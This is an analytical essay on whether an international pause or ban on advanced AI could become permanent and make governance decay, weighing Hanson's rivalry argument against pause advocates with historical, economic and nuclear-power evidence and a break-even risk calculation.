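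In 2011 Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, a moratorium that Barnett cites in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Parliament then voted to close all of the country's reactors, and the last shut down in 2023. Japan, where the Fukushima accident happened, also took its reactors offline, but began restarting them under new rules in 2015. A pause can evidently become permanent or be lifted. The German case is also awkward for Hanson, because Germans could compare their country with France, a neighbouring rival that kept its reactors running, and still did not change their minds.

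One economic argument against Grace is wolajacy's prediction of an AI winter. A loss of investor confidence might delay a restart for years, but it is a weak reason to expect a permanent halt, because better chips would make each new attempt cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, a project that costs $10 billion today would cost about $300 million after ten years, which many more investors could afford. AI research also recovered from winters in the 1970s and late 1980s. Wolajacy's argument is stronger if the pause also stops progress in chips, as MIRI's draft tries to do.

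Politics may be the bigger obstacle to ending a pause. Antra thinks politics makes unpausing "virtually impossible", and that AI developers and other governments can foresee this and will act accordingly. Antra also thinks government capacity is probably at its lowest since the Second World War, and expects lobbyists and threatened industries to write the rules. This is a reason to expect a badly run pause. But if Antra is right about capacity, governments declined while they had rivals, which hardly supports the idea that rivalry between states keeps governments effective.

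Readers raised the same worry about an earlier post by Grace, *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026), in which she argued that building the machinery for one pause would make later ones easier. One opponent predicted that campaigners would first demand outside scrutiny of the laboratories, then a halt to development, and finally a permanent halt. A more sympathetic reader wanted to discuss the conditions for lifting or extending a pause, and another thought the idea would have no chance without a framework that set out which conditions trigger which actions.

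Carlsmith explains why such conditions are hard to write. He calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". Red-lighting requires governments to detect forbidden activity. Green-lighting also requires them to test new systems and agree on the results, and he thinks this would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, without sharing algorithms and other secrets between competing countries. One supporter of a pause has said that it would be lifted when there was a global consensus to do so. Taken literally, that would let any one country prolong the pause by objecting.

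Some advocates plan for a restart in more detail. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international deal likely to be necessary. The plan's condition for resuming applies only if a rival refuses to stop, so it would not provide a way out of a the slowdown if negotiations succeeded.

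More fundamentally, Grace finds it odd that people who fear an endless pause seem to think today's society is much more capable of acting on its wishes than future societies will be. But anyone who accepts Hanson's argument about rot has a reason to think so. She and Hanson therefore disagree about what happens to institutions over several decades, and the attraction of advanced AI cannot settle that. Her case is easier to make, because rot would make a pause permanent only if the treaty organisation decayed and its member governments also became unable to abolish it or leave.

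### Decay compared with extinction

Supporters say the ban would be worth having even if everything went as badly as Hanson fears. A reader asked him why a horrendous treaty bureaucracy that stifled economic growth for centuries would be worse than the collapse of civilisation through AI. People living under a bad bureaucracy, or their descendants, can still reform it. Grace holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Carlsmith writes that if people oppose restraint but admit that human survival would require it in some realistic scenarios, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

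Hanson's reply rests on his judgements that AIs are unlikely to kill everyone soon and that an AI civilisation could be very valuable even without people. Evidence could change the first judgement, which is a forecast, but would barely affect the second, which is about values. Antra holds a similar view, valuing futures in which life and varied minds survive even if humans lose control, and finds it morally abhorrent to dismiss such futures. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk. Barnett cites an old calculation that favours delay, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from utilitarian premises that a delay of more than ten million years might be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point.

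Hanson can also argue, with less reliance on his values, that a pause might not produce much progress in controlling AI. A reader objected that reducing the risk did not require brilliant insights. The reader said that AI companies were making careless mistakes because they were in a hurry, and that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race came from foolish errors they could avoid by paying more attention to existing knowledge. When someone replied that the same reasoning would justify regulating anything, the reader limited it to products that their own designers say have a significant chance of conquering us. This is a strong response to Hanson's pessimism about research, and a pause of a few years might be enough to avoid such errors.

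Hanson could also argue that survival under a decaying system is not guaranteed. He expects cultural drift to shrink the world's population, and he thinks a world government might eventually destroy itself. But both would take a long time, during which people could notice and respond, whereas humanity could not recover from an extinction caused by AI. Someone who takes that danger seriously and wants humans in particular to survive has good reason to accept a considerable risk of bad government.

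### Costs that advocates already concede

Another of Hanson's readers was annoyed that he wrote as if supporters of a pause had never noticed its dangers. Hanson asked what was wrong with pointing them out anyway. The reader replied that he made the points look new, and Hanson said that reading and citing everything related to his post was "way too big of an ask". According to the reader, the leading advocates say that stopping a technology is almost always a bad idea, and they oppose it for nearly everything other than AI. They also say that doing it well looks unattainable, but that it is still part of the least bad path for AI.

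In his essay, Carlsmith favours "building the brakes", meaning the ability to stop if strong evidence shows it is necessary. His main worry is that international restraint would concentrate power, centralise AI development and give authoritarian countries an advantage. He also worries about a political backlash and about sudden jumps in capability after a halt. These are serious concessions, but they concern who would hold power and how a pause might fail. They do not address Hanson's particular fear that a pause could succeed, remain in well-meaning hands and still leave the world less able to correct itself.

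The same gap appears in Manheim's 2023 dispute with the AI researcher Nora Belrose. Belrose argued that a pause would probably fail, and that a successful one would require a global government, greatly raising the risk of permanent tyranny. Manheim called this a "scary false alternative". He wanted national governments to start monitoring compute and negotiate rules allowing only systems shown to be safe. He said that people had made the same argument against controlling nuclear weapons, but that those controls had worked reasonably well without leading to a global dictatorship.

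Belrose replied that if the efforts worked, she would put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2 percent. Manheim objected that she had not said what "working" meant, and that a new international body with military powers is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose thought there was some chance that an ordinary treaty would be enough, but that global governance would very likely be necessary.

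Manheim was answering a fear of tyranny, but his demand for detail is also a fair challenge to Hanson, who does not say in his essay on world government how much coordination is enough to make governance decay. MIRI's draft falls between Manheim's two descriptions because it includes ordinary treaty inspections but also military strikes and rules that two governments could rewrite for everyone.

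## Whether institutions without rivals decay, and how much it would matter

The world has always had many states, so nobody can directly measure what happens to governance when there are no rivals. The studies Hanson cites in his Overcoming Bias essay on rot deal with smaller systems: ancient states, companies, industries and nuclear power. Some give decent evidence that systems get worse with age, but almost none compares systems with rivals to systems without them, which is the comparison his objection needs.

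### Ageing states

The most relevant study came out after the essay, and Hanson added it to his references in December 2023. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states to see whether a state's chance of ending in a given year depends on its age. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

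The BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) describes research using two databases, one of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another of 291. In both, the risk of collapse rose over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off, even when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession. States may still keep ageing after that. Fragile states fall early, so the survivors are an unusually sturdy group, and their sturdiness could hide further decline.

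The finding has weaknesses. Luke Kemp, a co-author who built one of the databases, notes that an earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), Kemp also explains that the end of a state can mean anything from total collapse to a coup that replaces the ruling elite. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an ending, although Roman power kept growing for more than a century afterwards. So the study measures how long regimes last, which is only loosely related to how well they govern.

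Better evidence of lost adaptability comes from the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest. The BBC article reports that their populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of having no rivals, because the states in the study had neighbours. Old states may have fallen because neighbours noticed they were weak, in which case rivals provided the useful replacement that Hanson describes. Or they may have fallen because of exhausted soil or growing inequality, and would have fallen without any neighbours. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, increasing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. Complexity is close to Hanson's idea of rot, but they don't list a lack of rivals. To test whether that contributes, someone would have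 to compare how fast isolated and surrounded states aged.

Very large empires are a rough substitute for states without rivals, since few neighbours could threaten them. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE, includes nearly 700 that covered at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted 50 years or more. States became much bigger after 500 BCE but did not last longer, and most of the biggest survived only a few centuries. NZCity reports Kemp's estimate that empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average.

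The biggest empires did not last longest, even though they were safer from invasion, so they probably had more internal trouble than smaller states. This mildly supports Hanson, but the trouble could have come from size itself, because a large empire has to hold together distant and very different peoples. Kemp mainly blames inequality.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) reports a computer simulation in which about 30 percent of farming states collapsed from within and neighbours annexed the rest. Internal collapse was more common among larger states, because fewer rivals could invade them, and it ended all the largest empires. This is not evidence that a lack of rivals causes decay, because the simulation assumes that every state eventually runs out of elite positions for its growing population and then breaks down. Any state that no neighbour can conquer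 must therefore eventually collapse from within.

The timescale in Scheffer and colleagues' study is more helpful to supporters of a pause. If a treaty organisation aged as slowly as a premodern state, a pause of twenty or thirty years would end long before the risk peaked, but a lasting ban would still be in force by then.

### Older companies and crowded industries

Companies may be a better guide to how fast a modern organisation ages. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, and found that a company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same whatever its age. If that yearly rate is *λ*, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and half have disappeared after (ln 2)/*λ* years. Using one method, they estimated *λ* at 0.058, which gives a half-life of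 about 12 years. Using other methods, they got between 7 and 11 years, and they consider about ten typical.

This seems to count against rot, but the measure is crude. A company "dies" in the study when it stops reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 percent of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8 percent. Age is measured from a company's first appearance in the stock market data, so a century-old firm that has just listed its shares counts as new.

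Hanson accepts that older companies are no more likely to die. He bases his claim on their slower growth, citing *Firm Age, Productivity, and Intangible Capital* (Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi, 2020). A revised version of the paper analysed 408,185 yearly observations of Japanese companies, mostly with 50 or more employees. Sales grew fastest in young companies, and growth fell to about zero 30 to 40 years after founding.

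Slower growth could mean that a company has reached most of its potential customers. The productivity figures look more like decay. Hosono and colleagues estimated that what a company produced from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials rose until the company was about 20 years old and then dropped quickly. They trace the drop to older companies keeping their buildings and machines while their sales shrank. They also found that young companies invested more in software, research and better organisation. If a treaty organisation aged like a Japanese company, it might start to become rigid within two or three decades, much sooner than the evidence from ancient states suggests.

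But these companies had competitors, so their decline cannot have come from a lack of rivals. The studies of whole industries are more useful for judging whether a lack of rivals causes decline. Hanson writes that innovation falls greatly when very few companies dominate an industry. He cites work by the economists Michael Peneder and Martin Wörter, but their results support his claim less than the citation suggests.

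Peneder and Wörter (2013), in *Competition, R&D and Innovation*, used four surveys of Swiss companies between 1999 and 2008, which asked about research and the number of main competitors. They found an inverted U. When a company had few competitors, adding more made it likelier to do research, but beyond some point additional competitors made it less likely. Their model has three outcomes of particular interest:

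- a monopoly that no one can challenge, with little innovation
- a market with a few competitors and a lot of innovation
- a very crowded market with no innovation

A protected monopolist has little reason to invent something that would replace its own product. In a crowded market, a company cannot expect to profit from an invention for long.

Protected monopolies tend to perform poorly, which supports Hanson's fear of a single world system. But markets with only a few competitors tend to work well. This suggests that a handful of independent powers might be enough to prevent decay, and that the world could lose much of its variety without much harm. MIRI's draft treaty would create something like a protected monopoly only in AI policy.

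Economists also disagree about whether the curve is an inverted U. FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, a record of attempts to reproduce a well-known 2005 study of British industry, lists a reanalysis in which the inverted U did not hold. Peneder and Wörter themselves report that most empirical studies have found that competition reduces innovation. All of this research concerns companies deciding whether to invent products. The equivalent for a government would be repealing a bad rule or trying a new policy, which earns it no profit.

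### Why nuclear power became expensive

Nuclear power is Hanson's main example of a technology that regulation held back. In the comments under his 2026 post on pausing AI, he called it "the classic example" of people blocking a change indefinitely. A reader objected that the United States had 94 working reactors, China 63 and France 57. Hanson replied that nuclear power's potential was vastly larger. He has a point, since its share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent.

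Hanson's essay cites nuclear power as an industry that suffered from strict, globally coordinated regulation. If global coordination had caused the problem, costs should have risen similarly everywhere. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It found that costs soared in the United States, rose much more slowly in France and fell in South Korea. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues replied that these figures left out interest, and so understated the cost of long delays, and that no one had independently audited the South Korean numbers.

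Even with those doubts, national differences of this size count against a uniform global effect. But they don't show that regulation explains the whole gap, because South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly with the same group of companies, while American utilities ordered many different designs. The history does support the narrower claim that one country's rules and habits can cripple an industry there while it does better elsewhere.

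The comparison also shows why Hanson values variety. Without South Korea, people could easily conclude that reactors inevitably become more expensive. But a working alternative abroad can help people diagnose a problem without making them fix it. American regulators and utilities had the South Korean example for decades and did not match its costs.

### Unified China and divided Europe

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe eventually grew rich because no one managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. Europe had many rival states whose rulers had to compete, and people whom one ruler turned away could try another. China, by contrast, repeatedly reunified, and a single government usually dominated it.

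Historians often illustrate the difference with ocean exploration. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent huge fleets as far as East Africa, then stopped, and no other Chinese ruler could continue the voyages. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, but found a sponsor in Spain. The Ming case is the closest historical parallel to Hanson's worry about a ban, because a single decision ended ocean exploration across a whole civilisation.

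In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that China unified because its greatest danger, invasion from the steppe, came mainly from one direction, whereas Europe faced smaller threats from several sides. In their account, a single empire could keep taxes lower because it did not have to defend itself against a dozen neighbours, and its population grew faster in peacetime. But its losses were much greater on the rare occasions when its defences failed. This pattern fits the fear of a single point of failure better than the fear of gradual decay.

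Critics doubt that political division explains Europe's success. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the second half of the eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead largely because it had accessible coal and resources from the Americas. If he is right, China spent centuries under a dominant government without falling behind. India, like Europe, was divided for long periods, but it did not industrialise first. Rivalry also brought terrible wars, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands.

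China did have rivals, and the Mongols and later the Manchus conquered it. It could also replace bad governments from the inside. According to Washington State University's announcement of a study by Scheffer and colleagues, Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years. Rebels founded several of the dynasties that replaced them, including the Ming, whose founder was a peasant who rose against Mongol rule. So a system can be replaced without a foreign competitor, though this may involve decades of civil war.

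Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and exposed the country's military weakness. Within about fifty years, Japan had built modern industry and defeated Russia in a war. It recovered quickly partly because it could copy institutions that already worked elsewhere, but a stagnating world government would have no such models.

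### How bad decay would have to be

None of these studies gives a probability that an AI ban would make governance decay, but we can still calculate how bad the decay would have to be for the ban to do more harm than good. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a ban lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from *p*₀ to *p*₁ but has a chance *q* of causing lasting decay. Let *C* be the badness of the catastrophe and *D* the badness of the decay. The ban's expected benefit is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* and its expected cost is *q* × *D*. The two are equal when

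*D*/*C* = (*p*₀ − *p*₁)/*q*.

If the ban cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent and has a 20 percent chance of causing lasting decay, it is worthwhile if the decay would be less than 30 percent as bad as the catastrophe (0.06/0.20). If the ban instead cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, with the same chance of decay, the break-even point falls to 2.5 percent.

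| Chance that the ban causes lasting decay | Break-even badness if catastrophe risk falls from 10% to 4% | Break-even badness if catastrophe risk falls from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 1% |

A figure of 120 percent means that decay would have to be worse than the catastrophe for the ban to be a mistake. The estimate of AI risk matters as much as the estimate of decay. For someone with Hanson's low estimate of AI risk, the right-hand column applies, and even fairly mild decay could outweigh the ban's benefit.

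Suppose bad governance cut the growth of average income from 2 percent a year to 1 percent for a century. People would then be about 63 percent poorer than they would otherwise have been, but still 2.7 times as rich as people today. Most people would consider that far less than 30 percent as bad as everyone dying. But decay that permanently prevented humanity from solving its problems, or that ended in extinction, could easily pass that 30 percent threshold.

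The calculation leaves out the harm from delay. A ban would postpone whatever medicines and wealth advanced AI would have brought, whether or not governance decayed. If the delay were 2 percent as bad as the catastrophe, the break-even point in the main example would fall from 30 to 20 percent. In the low-risk example, a delay 0.5 percent as bad would cancel the benefit of the ban.

It also assumes that decay is permanent. If people had an even chance of reversing it early and with little loss, the probability of lasting decay would drop from 20 to 10 percent and the break-even point would double to 60 percent. How long the decay lasted would matter most to someone who cares about the very long run. Two bad centuries would be 0.02 percent of a million-year future, whereas extinction would end all of it.

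Finally, governance might decay without a ban, and only the additional risk should count against the ban. If the chance of lasting decay were 15 percent without a ban and 20 percent with one, the ban would add only five percentage points, and the break-even point would rise to 120 percent. Unrestricted AI could also make the problem worse by giving one country or company such a large lead that no rival could challenge it. But if AI would cure cultural drift, as Hanson hopes, the ban would account for more of the eventual decline.

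Decay could also weaken the ban. The example keeps the chance of catastrophe at 4 percent, but inspectors who had become slow and rigid might miss a secret AI project. Even supporters of a ban who care only about preventing catastrophe therefore have a reason to worry about decay.
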